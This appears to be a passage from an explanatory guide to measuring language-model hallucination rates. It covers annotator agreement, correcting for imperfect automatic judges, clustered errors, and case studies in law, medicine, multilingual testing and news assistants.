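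Crowd workers need more supervision than specialists. Pagnoni and colleagues gave theirs a tutorial and a test with a pass mark of 85%, then kept planting artificial errors to check their attention. They had first asked for a rating of each whole summary, but agreement was lower. Chen and colleagues let annotators edit the extracted claims before judging them, so that extraction mistakes didn't count as factual errors. Checking one prompt set takes about 120 hours at 12 minutes per sentence, even with only one person per sentence.

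Datasets also differ in how they handle disagreement between annotators. FRANK used a majority vote, while FaithBench's annotators discussed their differences but could keep their own verdicts. The choice of rule can greatly affect how many texts are labelled faithful. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two datasets with three expert labels per item. In one, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it full marks, while in the other a sentence counts if two of the three did. If each expert independently marked down 5% of faithful texts by mistake, the unanimous rule would reject about 14% of them and the majority rule less than 1%.

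### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators each mark 5 of 100 claims as errors:

| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: error** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **A: no error** | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 claims, which sounds good, but they agree on only one error. If both had marked five claims at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5% of the claims (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

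kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 92% of claims and chance agreement is 90.5%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.16. If each had marked half of the claims as errors and they had still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. *HIVE* (2026) is close to this second case, with annotators agreeing on the correctness of 94% of 120 answers and a kappa of 0.88.

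In FRANK, three workers gave each sentence one of two labels. Kappa, in a version for more than two annotators, was 0.58, although on average 91% of the workers sided with the majority. At least two of the three always agree, so that share can't fall below 67%, and 91% means that they split two to one on about 27% of sentences. The majority verdict was more reliable than this suggests. Its kappa with an expert's verdict was 0.86 on 201 sentences, probably because voting removes many individual mistakes.

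Bao and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. After discussion among the annotators, alpha was 0.75 for the clear-cut labels and 0.58 when "questionable" was counted as a separate category. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0.

In *HalluHard*, two students agreed on 92.5% of the claims they labelled in long responses. That would give a kappa of 0.85 if each had marked half of the claims as unsupported, but only 0.21 if each had marked 5%. Exact spans are even harder to agree on, and Belikova and Rykov point out that the same error can have several reasonable boundaries.

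### Oversights and real ambiguity

An annotator who misses a wrong date in a long passage will usually accept the correction when a colleague points it out. Other disagreements remain even when annotators are careful. Suppose a source says that Ilse Varnholt graduated from Copenhagen's technical college, and a summary says that she studied in the Danish capital. The source never calls Copenhagen the capital, but few readers would object. Whether this is an error depends on the annotation guidelines.

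FaithBench has separate labels for such cases. "Benign" means that the source doesn't contain the information but common knowledge or reasoning supports it. "Questionable" means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the source, or is neither supported by it nor true. The choice of which labels to count changes the hallucination rate a lot:

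| Model (2024) | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

Claude falls from fourth of ten models to joint seventh when benign additions count. (The rates are high because the summaries were hard cases.)

The rise in agreement after discussion suggests that many first-round differences were oversights, although some annotators may have deferred to others. More annotators and a majority vote can fix oversights. When a case is ambiguous, a vote only shows which reading was more popular among the people hired, so it is better to write a rule for such cases or keep them separate.

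### Rechecking gold labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models checked every claim. If a model disagreed with the stored label and three judges found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers reviewed the claim. They reviewed 344 claims, at about four minutes each, and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second round, they concluded that 117 claims had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole set), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong about the other 68.

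The most common ambiguity arose when the source had incomplete information, such as only a surname where the claim gave a full name. One case depended on whether the reader knew that "United" and "Red Devils" were the same football club, and others depended on whether 1,000 was close enough to 1,000.3.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of checkers. These are the top five of nine, by macro-F1:

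| Checker | Before (rank) | After (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

This comparison probably favours large language models somewhat. The researchers reviewed only labels that differed from a language model's verdict, so every correction moved the labels towards such a verdict, and a wrong label that matched all four models' verdicts stayed in the set. They left those four models out of the ranking but included o1, which comes from the same developer as two of them. They also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already discarded nearly half of the claims, mostly as unverifiable.

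Atasoy and colleagues rechecked two older sets of summaries with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When both models disagreed with the stored label, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one set and 87% on the other. However, the adjudicators could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them, and the models' verdicts counted as votes if the two adjudicators couldn't agree. A fairer test would hide where each verdict came from. Still, the result fits the finding that SAFE was usually right when it disagreed with crowd workers.

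Most benchmarks that label whole summaries define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that annotators often accept a summary that is mostly right. They had five open models judge each sentence separately. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst verdict for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. They then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed 61 as errors. A checker that catches such errors loses points when it is scored against these labels.

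### Single claims, whole responses and rankings

The right test for a checker depends on how it will be used. A checker that highlights errors for readers needs to judge single claims correctly, while one that measures how many responses contain an error needs to judge whole responses correctly. A checker used to choose between two models only needs to rank them correctly. The same checker can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

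Suppose 10% of model X's claims and 20% of model Y's are false, and two invented checkers judge equal numbers of claims from each:

| | Noisy checker | Uneven checker |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 50% | 95% |
| X's true claims wrongly flagged | 30% | 15% |
| Y's true claims wrongly flagged | 30% | 2% |
| **Correct verdicts** | **67%** | **92%** |
| Measured rate for X (truly 10%) | 32% | 23% |
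| Measured rate for Y (truly 20%) | 34% | 21% |

The noisy checker gets a third of the claims wrong but ranks the models correctly because its error rates are the same for both, though it would need over 4,000 claims per model to distinguish a two-point gap from chance. The uneven checker is right far more often but reverses the ranking. This could easily happen with real checkers. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found that five checkers tended to reject supported claims that shared few words with the source, so a model that paraphrases heavily could look less faithful than one that copies.

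FaithBench shows that automatic metrics can rank models well while judging individual summaries poorly. Its human labels (unwanted or questionable) put the ten models in almost the same order as Vectara's automatic leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Yet Vectara's HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of only 56% on the individual summaries, little better than guessing. This exaggerates the gap, because Bao and colleagues had selected summaries that were hard for detectors to classify. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reached 71.9% on FaithBench with a small Qwen model and a new prompting method.

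Pagnoni and colleagues found a more extreme case in FEQA, the metric based on question answering. Its scores rose with human scores across the whole collection, but the correlation fell to 0.00 after controlling for system and dataset. FEQA was therefore of some use for comparing systems, but not for identifying which of a system's summaries were wrong.

Errors on single claims can also add up within a response. In one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated a system's share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points, and the share of responses containing such a claim by up to 29.8 points. All five of Godbole and Jia's checkers had a balanced accuracy of 68–72% on this set, but three underestimated the error rates and two overestimated them. When comparing pairs of systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged whether the difference was statistically significant about 26% of the time, and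 Bespoke Labs' MiniCheck about 20%. Neither checker ever significantly favoured the system that people had found significantly worse.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose a share *h* of a model's claims are false. A judge's sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good claims that it passes. The flagged claims are then a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

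measured rate = sensitivity × *h* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*).

Here are the results for a judge that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of good ones, as shares of all claims:

| True rate | False claims flagged | Good claims flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 27.0% | 2.1% | 29.1% |

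When 30% of claims are bad, the judge misses about as many bad claims as it flags good ones, so the measured rate is nearly right. When only 1% are bad, the measured rate is almost four times too high, and about three-quarters of the flagged claims are good. Halving a low true rate therefore lowers the measured rate by much less than half, as also happens with a faulty answer key.

*HALP* (2026), a study of hallucination in vision-language models, considered GPT-4 suitable for large-scale labelling because it matched the human consensus in 97% of 200 cases. The study's hallucination rates ranged from 6% to 47% across domains. A 3% error rate is acceptable in the domain with the highest rate, but in the domain with the lowest, if all the errors were false alarms, about half of the flagged answers would contain no hallucination.

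If a published rate is 1%, the judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the good claims, or the rate would be higher. But it could have missed any number of false claims. The true rate could be 0% if every flag was a false alarm, or 2.5% if there were no false alarms and the judge caught only 40% of false claims. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 1% with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 300 good claims and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

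If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

*h* = (measured rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the 3.9% in the table, this gives a corrected rate of 1%. The error rates used in the correction are estimated from a sample that people have labelled. If the judge flagged 9 of 300 good claims in that sample, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 5.6%, and the corrected rate from 0% to about 2.6%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, to see whether labelling more good claims or more bad ones would narrow the interval most. When hallucinations are rare, labelling more good claims usually narrows it more.

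The correction can make estimates less accurate if the error rates come from a different model's text. Godbole and Jia measured a checker's error rates on one system and used them to correct its results for five others. For answers to web questions, the average error in the estimated rates fell from 14.4 points to 7.2. For one set of news summaries, it rose from 3.9 to 15.3.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing a judge's error rates between models can reverse a comparison. In one comparison, the more accurate model appeared to be worse, and the confidence interval excluded the right answer. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, this quantity was 0.09 when Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5's. Dividing by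 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler recommends measuring this quantity separately for each model before trusting a correction.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in the paper of that name, doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of claims, the judge labels all of them, and the estimate is

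human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the rest − judge's rate in the sample),

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people label 500 of 20,000 claims and find that 1.2% are false. The judge flags 4.8% of the same 500 claims but only 3.8% of the rest. The sample therefore probably contains slightly more false claims than usual. With λ at 0.23, the estimate falls to 1.2% + 0.23 × (3.8% − 4.8%) = 0.97%.

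The judge's bias doesn't affect the result on average. If the judge flags too many claims, it does so equally in the sample and in the rest, so the subtraction removes the excess. This works only if the sample is random, so a set of hard cases like FaithBench would not be suitable.

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction described in the section on judges, which can be less precise than using human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing λ from the data. For the judge in the table above and a true rate of 1%, the best λ is about 0.23, while setting λ to 1 would give three times the variance of an estimate based on human labels alone.

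Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons between translation systems. They show that when there are many more automatic labels than human ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the automatic and human labels. By this rule, the judge in the table would save 77% of the human labels at a true hallucination rate of 30%, but only 20% at a true rate of 1%. A judge therefore helps least with models that rarely hallucinate, which is consistent with the limit Dorner and colleagues proved.

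### Claims from the same response

In a test with 3,000 claims from 100 biographies, the claims aren't independent observations because errors cluster within biographies. A model that has little information about someone will probably get several facts about that person wrong. The checker's mistakes cluster too, since it may retrieve a page about a different person with the same name and reject every claim in the biography.

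*GYROval* (2026) cites a standard formula from survey research, the design effect, for how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of claims per response and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same response. With 30 claims per biography and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the 3,000 claims are worth only about 440 independent ones. For a measured hallucination rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval would be 7.2–12.8% instead of 8.9–11.1%.

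An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates the standard error directly from the scores:

clustered standard error = √(*SE*² + *S* ÷ *N*²),

where *SE* is the ordinary standard error and *N* is the total number of claims. To get *S*, take every pair of claims from the same response, multiply their distances from the average score, add up the products and double the sum. If claims in a response tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the error grows.

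Another method is to resample whole responses with replacement many times, recalculating the rate each time to see how much it varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this. Both methods need enough responses. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals can fail on small tests with clustered questions.

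The same arithmetic applies to the human labels used to validate a judge. With a within-response correlation of 0.2, labelling 30 claims from each of ten responses gives about as much information as 44 independent labels. Labelling one claim from each of 300 responses gives 300 independent labels, but annotators have to read 300 responses instead of ten.

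## Law, medicine and languages other than English

An annotator can check that a bridge opened in 1958 with little more than a search engine. Legal and medical claims are harder to check. A legal rule may hold in one US state but not another, or may have held until a higher court overturned it last year, and a web search may find pages supporting either version. An annotator without legal training might not notice that a page is about the wrong state. Claims written in Georgian are also harder to check, because fewer web pages could confirm them and fewer annotators can read them.

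General methods like FActScore also weight every error equally, although a tenfold dosing error in a patient's notes matters far more than a misspelled street name.

### Questions checked against case records

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, checked language models' answers against court records. They sampled 5,000 published cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked four models of the time 14 types of question about them. Existing databases had the answers to nine types, such as who wrote the majority opinion or whether the court affirmed the lower court's decision. On these, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Refusals didn't count as hallucinations, but they were rare.

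Those models are long out of date, and the error rates also depended on which cases were sampled. The researchers spread their sample across years and regions, so it included many obscure cases. Error rates were lowest for Supreme Court cases and highest for district court cases. Three of the four models did much better on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases.

The easiest question was whether a case existed. Every case in the main test was real, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes", and the models tended to do that. But on questions with a false premise, such as one about a dissent that a judge never wrote, Llama 2 often wrongly replied that the case or the judge didn't exist. The researchers still counted these replies as successful rejections of the premise.

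No database had answers to the five hardest types of question, such as what legal principle a case established, so Dahl and colleagues asked each of these questions twice and had GPT-4 check whether the answers contradicted each other. For questions about legal principles, at least 63% of the pairs were contradictory. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on the hallucination rate, because a model can also give the same wrong answer twice.

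But a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false. If a share *h* of single answers are false, the share of pairs with at least one false answer can be as high as 1 − (1 − *h*)². This reaches 63% only if *h* is at least 39%, so 39% is the safer lower bound for a single answer.

### Wrong answers and citations that don't support them

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They graded each response for correctness and then, if it was correct, for whether its citations supported it. Their example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

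| Response | Category | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate | Yes-or-no answer and citation both right: no |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Misgrounded | Yes |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete | No |
| No | Incorrect | Yes |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete | No |

Companies have used narrower definitions of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. The researchers point out that a tool would also meet that standard if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

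They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test in spring 2024. The last column below is recalculated from the published shares.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | nearly half |

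Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer usable answers. It could search only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, so it often lacked the material to answer.

Westlaw's rate was higher partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, whose hallucination rate was 17%, its rate would have been about 26%. Its actual rate was 33%, which suggests that it also made more errors per word.

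Many of the errors would be hard for a general checker to find. Lexis+ AI presented an abortion standard as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The case it cited was real, still valid and did describe the standard. Westlaw reported that an appeals court had found a law unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. A checker that looked only for matching text in the cited document could easily have accepted either claim.

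Magesh and colleagues graded every response by hand. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, re-graded 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). That is good agreement for open-ended legal questions, but legally trained graders still disagreed on about one response in seven.

The companies have had more than two years to improve these tools, so the rates are weak evidence of how current versions perform. The two-part grading is still useful, because a lawyer who finds that an answer is right may not check whether the cited case supports it.

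### Invented citations in court filings

Researchers and journalists also count court cases in which someone relied on citations invented by AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known database of these cases. Such lists show that the problem is real and how courts respond to it, but they can't provide a hallucination rate.

A case gets onto a list only if someone notices the invented citation, a court mentions it and the person keeping the list finds the decision. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, how many invented citations they removed before filing, or how many went unnoticed. An invented example shows how misleading the trend can be:

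| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of those that reach the list | 10% | 50% |
| **Cases on the list** | **20** | **250** |

The list grows more than twelvefold while the error rate falls by three-quarters. To measure the rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of filings, find out which ones involved AI and check every citation in them.

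### No credit for a material error

The Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, tests whether AI agents can produce complete pieces of legal work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, in which an agent reviews the documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition and drafts a memorandum. The agent fails the task if the memorandum misses any of 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues.

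Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is a separate version with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Version 1.1 also checks the finished work against the task's documents. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and "minor" if it is a real error that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Otherwise, a task's score is the share of three judge models that rate the work as meeting every criterion.

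These are some of the results from early December 2026:

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law had the top score, 20.8%, and lost most of its points by missing criteria rather than by hallucinating. It had about four material hallucinations in all 120 tasks, which can account for only about three of the lost points. A task fails if even one criterion is unmet, and meeting 94.4% of 57 criteria would still leave about three unmet.

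Hallucinations probably mattered much more for Muse Spark, which met the largest share of criteria among these models but had more than 50 times as many material hallucinations per task as Astra for Law. The last column is the closest to a hallucination rate, but it is a count per task, so longer work gives a model more chances to make an error. The check measures faithfulness to the supplied documents, which is only part of getting the law right.

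Small changes in the setup can also affect results. Vals AI runs the same benchmark with Harvey's own tools and grading procedure, and warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

### Clinical notes and planted details

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues generated 450 clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Doctors checked all 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them.

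In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on that detail. Hallucination rates for six models ranged from 50% to 82%. A prompt designed to prevent such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%.

Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences means about 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. If these were spread randomly across the notes, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

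The rest probably comes mostly from the prompts. Every prompt in the second study contained a false detail, whereas the first study's transcripts contained the information the models needed. The second study shows what can happen when a doctor's request contains a false detail, but not how often that occurs. If 1% of real requests contained one, a 66% failure rate on them would add only 0.66 percentage points to the overall rate.

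### Severity and omissions

Asgari and colleagues also graded how serious each error was. They classed an error as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They applied the same test to omissions, meaning information in the transcript that should have been in the note but wasn't.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 191 | 1,712 |
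| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of major errors. Splitting the note into claims and checking each one would miss these omissions, because an omitted symptom leaves no claim to check. The hallucination and omission rates can't be added together, since the first is a share of the note and the second a share of the transcript.

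Finding omissions requires medical judgment. Most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, and two doctors could disagree about whether to include a mild headache. They could also disagree about severity. If a stricter doctor moved a quarter of the 107 minor hallucinations into the major category, the rate of major hallucinations would rise by almost a third, from 0.65% to 0.85% of sentences, even though the notes were the same. Publishing the counts for each grade, along with how often graders agreed, lets readers see how much the reported rates depend on these judgments.

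### Translated tests and thin evidence

The easiest way to test a model in another language is to translate an English test, but translation can make the answer key wrong. Cats have nine lives in English proverbs but seven in Arabic ones, so a translated test that asks how many lives a cat has would count the usual Arabic answer as wrong. Translation can also make a name ambiguous or lose the detail that made a question precise. These errors make the model seem less accurate in the second language even if it is equally accurate in both.

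Writing new questions in each language avoids this, but then the questions differ, and so may their difficulty.

In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (2024), Kim Trong Vu, Michael Krumdick and colleagues tested each step of FActScore, a claim-by-claim checking method, in several languages. Models differed in how they extracted and judged facts, and none gave reliable scores across languages with different amounts of online text. Wikipedia's limited coverage in smaller languages also distorted the scores. Adding better sources of evidence improved the estimates in every language tested.

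As with claims about obscure people, a checker that finds less evidence in a smaller language will measure a higher hallucination rate there even if the model is equally accurate. Searching English pages as well would help check claims about world events, but would probably help less with claims about a local politician or a village festival.

### An estimate for 30 languages

Detectors also tend to have less training data outside English. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš machine-translated an English dataset to train a detector, then used it on answers from six families of open models in 30 languages. Since the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its counts:

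estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens).

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens. If its precision is 60%, 600 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. If its recall is 75%, those 600 are three-quarters of all hallucinated tokens, so the total is 800 and the estimated hallucination rate is 8% instead of 10%.

The researchers had human labels for only five languages, all with plenty of online text. For the others, they measured precision and recall on errors generated by a language model. The two kinds of test data gave similar estimates in the five languages, which is encouraging, but they might not in a language with much less text.

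Precision also depends on how common errors are. A detector has higher precision on test data with many planted errors than on ordinary answers with few, so the correction can leave the estimated rate too high. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity, described in the previous section, doesn't have this weakness.

Models wrote longer answers, with more hallucinated tokens in total, in languages with more online text. Hallucination rates adjusted for length showed no correlation with a language's presence online. This surprising result could mean that models make errors at similar rates across languages, or that the detector misses more errors in languages with less online text.

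### Facts that appear in one language

A model may answer a question correctly in one language but not in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. The researchers asked each question in its original language and in the other 11.

A model's accuracy across two languages can be reported as two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly in both the original language and the new one. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the original language that the model also answers correctly in the new one. If a model gets 60% right in the original language and 42% right in both, its overall success is 42% and its transfer score is 70% (42/60).

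An ordinary multilingual test would record only the wrong answer in the new language. The model could have never learned the fact, or it could have learned it but been unable to use it in that language. The transfer score distinguishes these two cases, though a badly translated question would also look like a failure to transfer.

### HalluScore

Alansari and Luqman (2026) wrote and collected questions in Arabic for *HalluScore*, translating only some from an English test. They dropped law as a subject because legal systems differ so much between Arab countries that many questions had no single correct answer.

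The researchers began with 1,500 questions and removed 347 for reasons such as ambiguity and conflicting sources. They tried the remaining 1,153 on 17 models and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more questions of the kinds that had caused errors, such as those with false premises. People labelled every model's answers to the resulting 827 questions.

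| Model | Factual hallucination rate, all questions | Rate on Arabic culture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% | 45.5% |
| Allam (Arabic) | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| o3 | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Jais (Arabic) | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| Noon (Arabic) | 85.0% | 88.6% |

The rates above 80% come from questions chosen to cause hallucinations, so they don't show how often these models answer Arabic questions incorrectly in general. The researchers discarded 826 questions that caused too few hallucinations, and the new ones targeted known weaknesses. They also selected questions using the same models they tested, so some of the failures on the 327 selected questions may have been due to chance.

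The results also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from Arabic, because the models didn't answer the same questions in English. They don't show that training a model specifically for Arabic makes it worse either, because the Arabic models had 9 billion parameters or fewer and the general models that did best were probably much larger. A fairer comparison would use models of similar size.

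The human labels followed some debatable rules. "I don't know" and cautious answers counted as free of hallucination, but an answer containing "many people believe" counted as a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman separately recorded correct answers with a false detail added, and reported rates of 0.04% or less. That can't be right, since one answer out of 827 is 0.12%. The figures are probably proportions, which would make the highest rate about 4%.

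### What the broadcasters' 45% counts

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

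Commentators could easily mistake this for a hallucination rate, but it combines several kinds of problem:

| Type of significant issue | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| **Any of the types rated** | **45%** |

The shares overlap because one response can have several problems. An accurate answer with no links to its sources counts towards the 45%. The 20% for accuracy is closer to a factual error rate. It includes only errors that could materially mislead a reader, but these may be outdated facts as well as invented ones. Counting minor issues of every type as well would raise the overall figure from 45% to 81%.

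Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its responses, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. All four assistants have changed since then.

The share of responses with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Each broadcaster's set had only about 120 responses, so a true rate of 45% could by chance be measured as anything from about 36% to 54%. The observed range is much wider, but the EBU and BBC warn against using it to compare languages. The prompts asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and some broadcasters have more of it online or have websites that are easier to search.

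The journalists may also have differed in strictness, despite shared instructions and checks on their ratings. Each broadcaster's staff rated only the responses to their own prompts, so poor ratings could reflect either a strict newsroom or a weak assistant. Having several newsrooms rate some of the same responses, in translation if necessary, would help distinguish the two.

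## Why published rates differ so widely

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) charts two hallucination rates for the same responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Lyubimova, writing for the news site Aigazine, reports that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error.

The table lists these alongside other recent rates. The SimpleQA results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The rate from Vectara's leaderboard comes secondhand from CodingFleet, a software vendor.

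| Rate | Model | Prompts | Web search | What the rate divides | Declining to answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Typical of ChatGPT use | Yes | Wrong claims ÷ all claims | Adds no claims | Model with web access |
| 5.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Typical of ChatGPT use | Yes | Responses with a major error ÷ all responses | Counts as error-free | Model with web access |
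| 9.3% | GPT-5.5 | Documents to summarise (Vectara) | No | Unfaithful summaries ÷ all summaries | Left out | Small trained checker |
| 38.2% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Niche questions (*HalluHard*) | Yes | Mostly unsupported cited claims ÷ cited claims checked | Adds no claims | Model that opens the sources |
| 40% | GPT-5 Thinking | SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | Counts as not wrong | Model with stored answers |
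| 52% | ChatGPT's default model, October 2025 | SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | Counts as not wrong | Model with stored answers |
| 73% | Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | No | Wrong answers ÷ all answers that aren't correct | Lowers the rate | Model with stored answers |

Differences between models explain only part of the variation in published rates. Three of the rows above describe a single model with web search on, and its rate ranges from 0.8% to 38.2%. Models do also differ on the same test. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of only 11% on the current version of AA-Omniscience.

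### Converting between claims and responses

If errors are independent, the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, converts the share of claims that are wrong, *p*, into the share of responses with at least one error.

| Claims that are wrong | 7 claims per response | 25 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 3% | 19% | 53% | 78% |
| 10% | 52% | 93% | 99% |

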